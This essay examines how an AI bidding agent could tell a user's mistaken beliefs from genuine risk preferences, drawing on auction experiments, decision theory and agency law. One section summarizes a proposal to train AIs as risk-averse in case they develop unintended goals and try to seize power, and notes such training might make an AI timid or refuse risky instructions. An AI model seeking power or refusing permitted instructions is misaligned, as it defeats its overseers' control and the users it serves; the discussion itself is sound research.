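*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a goal plus a planner. The goal scores every action in every situation. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases, turns the goal into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both parts from it.

Suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that watching her for longer would add nothing. For any goal whatsoever, there is a planner that turns that goal into exactly this behavior. (One such planner ignores the goal and always produces the behavior.) The behavior therefore rules out no goal at all. Here are five explanations of the same $60 bid:

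| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Profit, with some certainty | Correctly |
| Profit only | Correctly, except that she miscounts her rivals |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit of bidding $60 |
| To bid $60, for its own sake | Correctly |
| To avoid profit and certainty | By always picking what is worst for her goal |

An agent that believed the last explanation would try to lose her money. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that, whatever an agent does in this state of ignorance, there is some possible goal for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

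They show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. The last explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. The habit and the love of bidding $60 are among the simplest explanations, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior. A sensible explanation takes more information, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how large they are. They argue for this last step but don't prove it, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to write the explanation down.

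People nevertheless read each other's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, called normative assumptions. A bidding agent could assume that its user would rather pay less for the same lens, and that she neither likes particular numbers for their own sake nor bids them out of habit. This leaves the first two explanations, which the agent can distinguish by telling her how many rivals she has and seeing what she then bids. But it must also assume that her new bid is a better guide to what she wants than her earlier one. Asking her directly doesn't avoid the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behavior that the agent must interpret.

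Every test below relies on some assumption of this kind. Bernheim and colleagues also point out that evidence from any of these tests can show only that a person misunderstood her options or failed to find the best one. If she understands all the consequences and still prefers the cautious bid, no further fact could prove her wrong.

### Correcting a false belief

The simplest test is to give the user the facts and see whether her choice changes. Giving bidders accurate odds ended most of the overbidding in one of the earlier auction experiments but not in others, so the agent has to try this with its own user.

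Bernheim and colleagues tested whether misunderstanding explains ordinary caution. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as a sure amount and a lottery that paid $30 or nothing. The sure amount was $1 more than the lottery's average payout in about half of these choices and $1 less in the others, so a risk-neutral person would take it about half the time. Two-thirds of the participants had to fill in a table of the possible payments and their chances before each choice. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when they had filled in the table correctly and 67% when they had not, so the people who understood the lotteries were, if anything, more cautious.

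A choice can pass a check like this and still be a mistake. When Bernheim and colleagues gave the same people riskless choices, in which one option was worth more, about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table. If the user lowers her bid when she learns that she has two rivals, the agent has found a mistaken belief. If she still bids $60, the agent has ruled out that belief but not other mistakes.

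An agent also shouldn't assume that a user who hesitates is making a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to rate their confidence in each choice and then explain any doubts. When people doubted a risky choice, their main reason suggested a possible error, such as not having understood the options, only 22% of the time. Half the time, they mainly worried that the option they had picked might turn out badly. A user who says "I'm not sure about this" may fully understand the bid, so the agent should ask what she is unsure of.

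### Showing the user a conflict

A second test checks whether the user's own choices are consistent. Decision theorists have proposed axioms that a rational person's choices should satisfy. One is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another is independence, which the Allais pattern violates. If the user's choices violate an axiom, the agent can show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to change anything.

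Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. For each of six axioms, participants first decided whether to let it make a choice for them, with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the axiom, or leave both alone.

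About 85% of participants adopted each axiom, while about 10% adopted rules that prescribed the opposite, so they were not just agreeing to everything. But those who adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who did not. When participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. For the independence axiom, they changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved.

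Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar method with 596 Cornell students and hypothetical retirement investments. They split the standard axioms into simpler ones and showed students pairs of choices that should have matched. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. These students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs in their original choices but only 1.9% of the consistent pairs, which Benjamin and colleagues included to check whether people change their answers merely because someone asks.

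The students' choices became more consistent, with random error falling by an estimated 70%, but their average risk aversion showed no systematic change, although the estimates of it were noisy. This fits the theory, because a person can be very cautious without breaking any axiom. The lens bidder whose utility is her profit to the power 2/3 satisfies them all, so an agent that showed her pairs of her own choices would find no inconsistency for her to revise. The test can detect an inconsistent attitude to risk, but not a consistent one that costs the user money.

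Later work casts doubt on how many violations are mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look good by presenting them next to absurd rules, and had given people no reason to reject them. They dropped the absurd rules, used lotteries in which breaking an axiom could spare someone regret, and let all 237 participants reconsider all their choices. A quarter of the results were violations they could classify clearly. In about 70% of these, the participant kept the choice and rejected the axiom, and in 30% the participant accepted the axiom and changed the choice.

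Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the six axioms. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

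A user's decision to revise a bid is better evidence of a mistake than a refusal to revise is of a preference. If she looks at two of her bids and says one is wrong, she has probably found a mistake, especially if she leaves her consistent bids alone. If she changes nothing, she may have a reason for the difference, or she may not have understood the explanation. The agent can ask her to explain the difference in her own words, and should mention a reason for keeping both bids as well as a reason for changing one.

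### Taking away the risk

If a user values a risky offer strangely, she may have unusual tastes or trouble combining the amounts and the odds. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk and keeping the difficulty. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at $18 has made an error, because dislike of risk can't explain the lower value.

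The main experiment had 184 participants, and further versions brought the total to 673. Like Tversky and Kahneman's students, people overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, but they did the same with the mirrors to roughly the same degree. Apparent loss aversion also showed up in mirrors that could not produce a loss. The people who showed these patterns most strongly in the lotteries tended to show them in the mirrors too. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that welfare analysis should not treat them as preferences.

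Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that the design confused people. They found that the similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that Oprea doesn't explain how complexity would produce the particular pattern prospect theory predicts.

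In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the pattern disappears only if one drops those participants and also uses the median. He still finds it in the mean of the remaining quarter, and he argues that the median describes these data poorly. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he says that he is asking what prospect theory describes, not rejecting it. Both sides could be right about the numbers if most careful participants valued the mirrors correctly and a minority made large errors in the same direction. An agent would then have to find out which group its user belongs to.

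Bernheim and colleagues instead propose that people mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones and applied their usual caution. In their main experiment, participants who wrongly described a riskless task as risky chose the option that looked safe 71% of the time. The others chose it 53% of the time, close to the 50% that correct choices would produce. In a later version with 1,200 people that followed Oprea's format more closely, a reminder that the task involved no risk cut safe-looking choices from 60% to 53%. In the real lotteries, participants chose the safe option 76% to 78% of the time, with or without the reminder.

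Oprea suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, attentive people should look less cautious in real lotteries. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, attentive people looked slightly more cautious, taking the safe option 77% of the time compared with 71% for the rest. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary caution about small sums is not just bad arithmetic. The evidence is weaker for long shots and losses, because Bernheim and colleagues tested only caution and the Allais pattern.

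An agent can run a small version of this test. Suppose a user would pay $14 for a 5% chance of $100, like the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The agent could describe a voucher that is certain to pay 5% of $100, check that she understands it is certain, and ask what she would pay for it. If she again says $14, she is having trouble with percentages, and the agent should do the arithmetic for her. If she says $5, she can do the arithmetic, and the extra $9 she would pay for the gamble has something to do with the risk, though she doesn't necessarily enjoy it.

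### Letting the user gain experience

Someone who makes a choice only once may not know what it is like to live with the results. In a 2006 experiment on the Allais pattern, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people choose between lotteries repeatedly. People's choices moved toward expected utility when they could see how their lotteries turned out, but less so when they could only think the choices over. Herweg and colleagues review several studies and report that repeating or revisiting choices tends to make people more consistent with expected utility.

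Experience can also create a bias. The Penn State students who kept seeing the bargains they had missed were still bidding high after 100 decisions, though it cost them money. A user gets one-sided feedback if she sees the price of every lens she loses but never how much her high bids add to the price of those she wins. An agent could run practice auctions that show both, including her total profit at $53.33 and at $60. If she still prefers $60 after 50 of these, she probably understands the consequences. She may only have formed a habit, though, so the agent should also ask why she prefers it.

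### Correcting the measurements

The tests so far all need the user's time. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for cases where an adviser can't go back to the person and discuss her choices. They assume that people choose as prospect theory describes but should choose by expected utility. The adviser uses prospect theory to estimate the person's utility curve from her choices, removing the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion. The adviser then puts that curve into the expected utility formula to decide what is best for her.

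Suppose a user values a 50% chance of $100 at $40. If her utility is x^r and she takes the odds at face value, r is 0.76, as calculated earlier. But under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the average person gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.42. On that assumption,

40^r = 0.42 × 100^r

and r is about 0.95. Most of her apparent caution was probability weighting, and her utility curve is nearly straight. With the earlier formula for the lens auction, b = 2v / (2 + r), the uncorrected figure gives a bid of $58.04 and the corrected figure gives $54.33. The method keeps the caution that comes from her utility curve, so it doesn't push her all the way to the risk-neutral $53.33.

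Loss aversion can make a larger difference. Suppose a user with a straight utility curve refuses a deal that is equally likely to gain her $150 or cost her $100. If she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, losing $100 matters as much to her as gaining $225, which explains the refusal. An agent using the correction would accept the deal for her because it gains $25 on average.

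Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the proposal on two standard ways of measuring utility, which should agree but usually don't. The correction removed the discrepancy. This suggests they had found a real distortion in the measurements, but it doesn't show that the people they studied would want an adviser to ignore that distortion.

The correction uses averages, so it can be wrong for an individual user. If the user who named $40 takes a 50% chance at face value, her r is 0.76, and lowering her bid to $54.33 leaves her 28 cents worse off by her own valuation. An agent could estimate her probability weighting separately, but that takes more questions. A larger problem is that the correction assumes expected utility is the right standard. Many participants in Herweg and colleagues' experiment rejected its axioms after seeing what they implied, and a person who would feel a $100 loss very keenly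 might object to an agent that treated the feeling as a mistake. Oprea's results support the correction if they hold up, since they suggest that probability weighting and loss aversion are errors.

Bleichrodt and colleagues offered the method as a fallback, which an agent that can talk to its user seldom needs. The agent could instead show her both bids, explain that the lower one assumes she underrates 50–50 chances, and ask which she wants.

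### Is regret a mistake?

Regret is harder to classify because it concerns a feeling that has not happened yet. Herweg and colleagues gave participants a choice, adapted from a 1992 experiment, between two lotteries whose results depend on the same random draw:

| Chance | Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 has a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 is better by any standard based only on the money. But someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that she could have had €30. If she picks Lottery 2, the most she can miss out on is €21. In the 1992 experiment, 42% of the 90 participants picked Lottery 2.

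Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1982 that such a choice can be rational, because regret is painful and a person may reasonably pay to avoid it. Lottery 2 costs her 36 cents on average, which is money well spent if she would pay more than that to avoid the worst regret. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) develops this idea into a general theory in which a person's payoff includes regret and depends on what she believes afterwards.

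Opponents reply that a person's choice should depend only on what she ends up with. On this view, the user who picks Lottery 2 accepts worse odds because she compares what she gets with what she might have had. That comparison can no longer help her, so she would do better to stop making it. But she may be unable to stop, and an agent that bids as if she could will still leave her with the regret.

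Lottery 2 is also the right choice only for someone who finds large regrets disproportionately painful. If each euro missed hurts equally, Lottery 1 is still better, because the average amount missed is €7.62, compared with €7.98 for Lottery 2. Similarly, suppose that in the lens auction each dollar the user overpays hurts as much as each dollar of profit she misses. Her regret is then proportional to the gap between the profit she could have made with perfect hindsight and the profit she did make. Her bid can't change the first amount, so she minimizes her expected regret by maximizing her expected profit, which means bidding $53.33.

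The regretful user bids $60 only because missing a bargain hurts her and overpaying doesn't. An agent can check this by asking how she would feel if she won at $60 and learned that the next bid was $40. If she says that would be as bad as missing a bargain, she had overlooked the regret of overpaying and may want to lower her bid.

Her regret could also be real but smaller than she expects. *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) compared the regret people predicted with the regret they felt. Subway riders overestimated how much more they would regret just missing a train than missing it by a wide margin. Students made the same error about narrowly losing a contest. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realize. A bidder who pays extra to avoid losing by a dollar may be making the same mistake. The negotiation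 study mentioned earlier found a similar error over lost deals, though not over coursework marks.

Other evidence suggests that people don't always see regret as a mistake to correct. Benjamin and colleagues found one axiom that people violated no less often after repeatedly reconsidering their choices. It requires a person to make the same choice whether or not she knows what else could have happened beforehand. In an earlier abstract, they described this exception as related to regret.

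A user's desire to avoid regret can be a reasonable preference that rests on a mistaken forecast of how bad the regret will feel. An agent can test the forecast by asking the user, before an auction, how bad she would feel about losing at $62 and, if she does lose, asking how bad she feels. After several losses, it can show her both sets of answers. If they match, the agent should take her regret into account when deciding how much to bid.

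Even then, a higher bid may be an expensive way to avoid regret. With the earlier figures, bidding $60 earns the lens bidder $16.20 on average, or $14.62 after subtracting $1.58 for regret. If hiding the winning price would remove her regret, she could bid $53.33 and keep the full average of $17.07. The agent should ask before hiding prices, since she may want to know them for other reasons, and not knowing may bother her just as much.

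### Which test to use

The user's own words often suggest where to start. A result in the third column of the table is a reason for the agent to think she has made a mistake, but the agent may still lack permission to overrule her. A result in the last column makes a preference more likely but doesn't prove it.

| User's statement | Test | Sign of a mistake | Sign of a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
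| "Everyone will want this one" | State the number of rivals and how often each bid would win | Her bid falls | Her bid stays the same |
| "I'd rather pay more and be sure" | Show the odds and average profit for each bid, then run practice auctions | She lowers her bid once she sees what certainty costs | She knows the cost and still wants to pay it |
| "It's only a 5% chance, but I'd pay $14" | Offer 5% of $100 for certain | She still says $14, knowing that it is certain | She says $5 and still wants the long shot at $14 |
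| "Play it safe here, but take a chance there" | Show both choices together, with a reason to change and a reason not to | She changes one and leaves her consistent choices alone | She can explain why the two cases differ |
| "I'd kick myself if it went for $62" | Ask about overpaying too, and compare predicted regret with felt regret | She had overlooked overpaying, or felt much less regret than she predicted | Missed bargains hurt her as much as she predicted, and more than overpaying |
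| "I'm not sure about this" | Ask what she is unsure of | She misunderstood the options | She understands them and is worried about the outcome |

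## Whether to serve the user's preferences or the user's welfare

An agent that has identified why its user wants to bid $60 for the lens must still decide whether to bid that amount. The three users from earlier each value the lens at $80 and face two rivals. One wants to bid $60 because she is risk-averse, one because she dreads losing at a price she would have paid, and one because she thinks she has three rivals. Lowering the bid to $53.33 would raise each user's average profit by 87 cents. Some philosophers and economists would have the agent act on the user's preferences, while others would have it do what is best for her, even if she would choose something else.

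### Acting on the user's attitude

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that caution can be a reasonable way to pursue one's goals. In her view, two people who want the same things equally and agree on the odds can still reasonably differ over how to pursue them. One may think it wiser to secure something fairly good than to take a chance on something very good.

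Buchak's theory lets a person give a good outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose every dollar matters equally to the risk-averse user, but she gives a chance p of winning a weight of p^1.5. Her best bid is then $60. She knows that this bid wins 81% of the time, but she gives winning a weight of only 0.81^1.5, or 0.73, because she gets nothing in the other 19% of cases. The misinformed user also acts as if a $60 bid won 73% of the time, but because she believes it does. If both users saw the true figure of 81%, only the misinformed one would have a reason to change her bid.

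Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this defence of caution may not justify an agent that copies the user's caution. If caution is only a means of getting what the user values, she loses nothing when an agent gets it for her by other means. They imagine a cautious investor whose adviser makes a reckless bet with her retirement savings and happens to win. He has harmed her only if she minds the risk to her savings and not just the outcome. They conclude that copying a user's attitude to risk makes most sense if people value that attitude for its own sake.

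The agent, however, has to bid before it knows who will win. A bid of $53.33 leaves the user without the lens 36% of the time, compared with 19% for $60. The lower bid is better only if she should care about nothing except average profit, which a cautious user denies. In a single auction, she never receives the average. This reply is much weaker for the camera-repair firm, which bids on 100 lenses and ends the year with close to the average profit.

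Other critics of correction doubt that there is a more rational version of the user for the agent to serve. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize attempts to work out what a person would have chosen if nothing had distorted her reasoning. They argue that those who make these attempts imagine a rational agent trapped inside each person, with consistent preferences and a psychology that nobody explains.

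In one of their examples, an experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake, though being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to double its value. They also imagine Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on what is at the front of the counter. If the position of the cream cake would still affect Joe even if he had perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control, then better reasoning would not reveal what he really prefers.

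Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that an adviser can correct a person's preferences without assuming that she has an inner rational agent. The adviser can look for a consistent set of preferences by relying on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. But preferences can often be made consistent in more than one way. When someone's choices show the Allais pattern, expected utility theory implies that one of them should change but doesn't determine which. This approach also gives no reason to correct the risk-averse lens bidder, whose preferences are already consistent.

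Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because she would rather pay less. The misinformed bidder's case is similar, since the number of rivals doesn't depend on how she sees the auction.

In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they want, even if what they want keeps changing. An agent that followed this advice would show the user several bids with their true odds and make the one she picked. But she may be using an agent to avoid such choices. The agent's wording can also influence which bid she picks. If it tells her that she is "currently winning", she may start to think of the lens as hers and offer more to keep it.

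### Acting for the user's welfare

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare without assuming a hidden set of true preferences. Their method, as Infante and colleagues describe it, starts with the choices a person would make in different conditions. An adviser discards the choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or act on it. If the person consistently prefers one option in the remaining choices, the adviser treats it as better for her. Otherwise, the method doesn't determine which option is better. In later work with Dmitry Taubinsky, Bernheim also treats misunderstanding the options as a reason to discard a choice.

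On this approach, the agent should replace the misinformed user's $60 bid with the $53.33 she bids when she knows the facts. The risk-averse user bids $60 however well she understands the auction, so the agent should bid $60 for her.

The regretful user is harder to advise. She bids $60 if losers see the winning price and $53.33 if they don't, and she understands the auction in both cases. If the adviser treats seeing the price as an irrelevant detail, like the position of the cake, her choices conflict and Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank the two bids. If the adviser treats it as part of the outcome, her choices don't conflict, and $60 is the better bid whenever losers will see the price. Bernheim and Rangel leave the adviser to decide which details are irrelevant.

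Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to find mistaken beliefs that requires even fewer judgments about a person's tastes. It assumes only that she prefers more money to less and a higher chance of a prize to a lower one. Suppose the agent lets the misinformed user choose between a 75% chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if a $60 bid would have won a similar auction she did not enter. She thinks such a bid wins 73% of the time, so she takes the 75% chance, although the bet pays 81% of the time. Her choice reveals a mistaken belief whatever her attitude to risk. The agent can then work out what she would bid if she knew the odds.

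Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* recommends influencing people's choices for their benefit without removing any options. The agent could suggest $53.33 and let the user change it. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter. They want the influence to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues object that this standard assumes people have stable judgments, but the influence works only because people's choices change with how the options are presented.

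A suggested bid does little harm to a user who knows what she wants and checks her agent's suggestions, because she can reject it. But if she has delegated the bid so that she doesn't have to look, the suggested bid is the agent's decision. The regretful user would discover the lower bid only after losing the lens at a price she would have paid.

An agent can also serve a user's welfare without pushing her toward risk neutrality. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who report a widespread view that welfare should be measured with a utility function estimated from the person's own behavior. Harrison and Ross attribute this view mainly to concerns about paternalism.

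Suppose the risk-averse user's lottery choices show that her utility is her profit to the power 2/3, but she gets carried away and wants to bid $65. By her own measure, a $65 bid is worth 68 cents less to her than a $60 bid. An agent using this standard would lower her bid to $60 and no further.

An agent using the same procedure could badly misjudge the regretful user. She would ask $2.40 for the lottery ticket described earlier, which makes her look risk-seeking. An agent that fitted a utility curve to this answer would bid about $47.66 for her. Her average profit would be $16.53, but she would suffer $5.45 of expected regret, leaving her $3.55 worse off than if the agent had bid $60. The agent could avoid this by estimating her attitude from past auctions instead. But if it did that for every user, it would treat the misinformed user's mistake as part of her attitude.

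### Copying the user or offering her settings

Clatterbuck and colleagues' contrast between a proxy and an off-the-shelf tool offers a middle course. They suggest that users want good results, control over the agent and some ability to predict what it will do. A proxy gives the user control by matching her closely, while a tool does so by letting her choose among a few settings whose results the provider has published.

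The model for the tool is the menu of funds in a retirement plan. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in a conservative portfolio in 1970 would have grown to $389,519 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. The same sum in an aggressive portfolio would have grown to $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The investor chooses between caution and growth, but the experts who design the menu don't offer a portfolio made up entirely of stocks.

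A bidding agent could offer three settings for the lens:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win |
|---|---|---|
| $53.33 | 64% | $26.67 |
| $57 | 73% | $23 |
| $60 | 81% | $20 |

The risk-averse and regretful users would pick $60. The misinformed user would pick $53.33, because the published odds would replace her own guess. The odds must come from auctions with the same number of rivals as hers, or they would introduce a new mistake.

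A menu can't fit every user exactly, but the loss may be small. A slightly more cautious user whose ideal bid is $62 would lose only about 11 cents by her own valuation if she had to bid $60. Matching the user's attitude to risk also matters less in a sealed auction than in other tasks. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a representative should portray its client faithfully, as an assistant does when it writes emails in her name. But almost nobody sees a sealed bid, so the main reason to match her attitude there is that her money is at stake and she will feel any disappointment.

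The agent also needs a default for when it knows nothing about the user's attitude to risk. Buchak argues that someone deciding for a person whose attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver may fix them without asking, even if that makes everyone late, but needs everyone's permission to drive with them broken.

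Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle gives too little weight to missed gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious may avoid losses, but she can still reasonably complain that she lost the chance of a better return.

The lens auction supports their objection. Suppose the square-root curve is the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that Buchak's principle leads the agent to bid $64. If the user turns out to be risk-neutral, this bid costs her $2.32 in average profit. If the agent instead bids $53.33 and she turns out to have the square-root curve, she loses $2.67 by her own valuation. The two errors are about equally bad, and a bid of $59 would cost her no more than 71 cents in either case. In the seatbelt case, one error risks lives and the other wastes part of a morning, so extreme caution makes more sense.

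It may also be unclear which bid is cautious. A high bid reduces the user's risk of missing out on the lens, but raises her risk of overpaying if she has overstated its value.

### One user or a hundred thousand

A provider controls far more bids than any one user makes. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that this can change which attitude to risk is reasonable. She imagines a rescue service that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma thinks that choice could be reasonable.

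Now suppose a designer must make the same choice in advance for 100 such cases with independent outcomes. The safe choice saves 100 people. The risky choice saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that the safe choice is now unreasonably cautious. An AI system that acts for individual users should therefore be able to share their caution, while one that acts for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral. She uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the system acts for.

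Suppose an agent bids for a lens on behalf of 100,000 users, each in a separate auction. If it bids $60, about 81,000 of them get a lens and their combined profit is about $1.62 million. If it bids $53.33, about 64,000 get one and the combined profit is about $1.71 million. The provider can be practically certain that the lower bid will produce the higher total.

No user receives that total, though. Another 17,000 people go without a lens, and the others' savings don't compensate them. A rescue service is responsible for all the lives it could save, and the repair firm keeps the profit from all its lenses. Thoma's argument therefore supports risk neutrality much better for the rescue service and the repair firm than for private bidders.

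Thoma sees problems with both answers. A designer's single decision affects thousands of cases, so it would be strange to ignore the combined result. But if people can reasonably disagree about risk, companies and governments have a reason not to impose one attitude to it. She also thinks it unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's point of view. For bids made with the user's own money, a menu resolves much of this conflict, because the designer publishes the combined results and the user decides how to respond.

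The argument changes again if the agents affect one another. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma's summary of her argument, notes that designers who consider all the agents together can ask which driving styles are safest when self-driving cars share the road. If one provider's agents bid for all three bidders in a lens auction and lowered every bid in the same proportion, each user would keep her chance of winning and pay less. Even the most cautious user would welcome this, but the seller would lose everything the users saved and could reasonably call it collusion.

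### Where the positions agree

The table shows what each position implies for the three users when every agent knows the true odds and every user looks at any options she is shown.

| Position | Risk-averse user | Regretful user | Misinformed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's bid | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Copy her attitude but use the true odds | $60 | $60 | $53.33 |
| Discard choices made in poor conditions | $60 | $60 or no answer | $53.33 |
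| Maximize expected utility from money alone | $60 | $53.33 | $53.33 |
| Estimate her utility from lottery choices | $60 | About $48 | $53.33 |
| Suggest $53.33, with the odds | $60 | $60 | $53.33 |
| Offer a menu of settings | $60 | $60 | $53.33 |
| Assume caution until her attitude is known | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| Maximize the total profit of all users | $53.33 | $53.33 | $53.33 |

Under most positions, the agent should lower the misinformed user's bid, because the positions disagree about what she should want, while her mistake is about a fact. The main exception is the view that the agent should copy her bid exactly, and even defenders of that view would have little reason to object if the agent first told her how many rivals she has. The $64 bid is only a starting point for an agent that has not yet learned her attitude to risk.

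An agent that maximizes expected utility will keep the risk-averse user's $60 bid if she is cautious because each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. If she is cautious because she gives winning less weight than its probability, as Buchak allows, the agent will treat that underweighting as an error and bid $53.33.

The positions differ most over the regretful user, because they differ on whether a painful discovery is part of the outcome. If the agent has good evidence that she really feels this regret, the case for ignoring it is weak, because a lower bid makes her more likely to feel it. A builder can therefore correct factual errors without settling the philosophical dispute, but has to decide whether regret counts.

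### Training AIs to be cautious for safety

A provider may also want to make its AI cautious for a reason unrelated to the user's welfare. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, in case they develop unintended goals and try to seize power to pursue them. If such an AI were risk-neutral and estimated its chance of success at 50%, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe's resources to get it to cooperate.

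An AI that cared much less about each extra dollar would cooperate for far less money. In Forethought's main example, the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI would cooperate for about $394 even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would keep their promise to pay.

In principle, such an AI could still serve a bold user. Hedge fund traders are cautious about their own wealth, but their pay encourages them to take more risk with the fund's money. Forethought argues that developers could similarly pay AIs to take whatever attitude toward the user's wealth the developers want. Suppose a bold user's utility is her profit to the power 4/3, so that her best bid for the lens is $48. If the AI earned a few cents in proportion to that utility, its caution about its own wealth would hardly affect its bid, which would be almost exactly $48.

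The conflict would arise if the training also made the AI cautious with the user's money. If the AI treated her profit as its own wealth, it would bid about $55.50, leaving her 94 cents worse off by her own valuation. It would also keep bidding $55.50 however many lenses a firm asked it to buy, because with this kind of utility function, repeating independent risks does not make them more acceptable. Forethought considers this property a safety advantage because it makes the AI harder to argue out of its caution, but it would be a disadvantage in a purchasing agent.

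Forethought acknowledges that the training might make an AI generally timid, or make it refuse instructions it considers too risky. It expects less trouble if the AI's main goal is to follow instructions within set limits, and recommends experiments to find out what character the training produces. A provider could test this by giving its agent the same bold instructions before and after the training. If the agent's bids for the lens rose from $48 toward $55.50, the caution meant for the AI's own resources would also be affecting how it handles the user's money.

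## What agency and fiduciary law require

If a human broker were bidding for the cautious lens bidder, US law would usually require him to advise her about her $60 bid and then do as she says, so he would not have to settle the philosophical dispute over it. The main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Agency, in this sense, is a relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. When an AI agent bids for a user, the user is in the principal's position.

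### What a human agent owes

A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority she gave him and comply with her lawful instructions. He must also show the care and competence normal for agents in similar work. LawShelf's *The Principal Agent Relationship* lists another duty, to make a reasonable attempt to give her relevant facts.

Suppose the lens bidder orders her broker to bid $60. His duty of care requires him to work out the odds. He should then tell her that she has two rivals and that bidding $53.33 would earn her 87 cents more on average. If she still wants to bid $60, he must do so. If he secretly bids $53.33 and a rival wins with $57, he has lost her a lens that would have left her $20 ahead. He can't defend himself by showing that his bid was better on average.

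The same applies to a client who is too bold. If she orders a $40 bid in the hope of a bargain, she will win only 36% of the time and give up $2.67 of expected profit. Her broker should warn her and then place the bid. He can resign if he finds the order too foolish to carry out, but he can't quietly bid more.

An agent's duty to act for the principal's benefit usually doesn't allow him to correct her attitude to risk. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains why. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries (people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first) are substitutes who decide what is best for that person. An agent has to read his instructions as he reasonably thinks the principal would want them read at the moment he acts.

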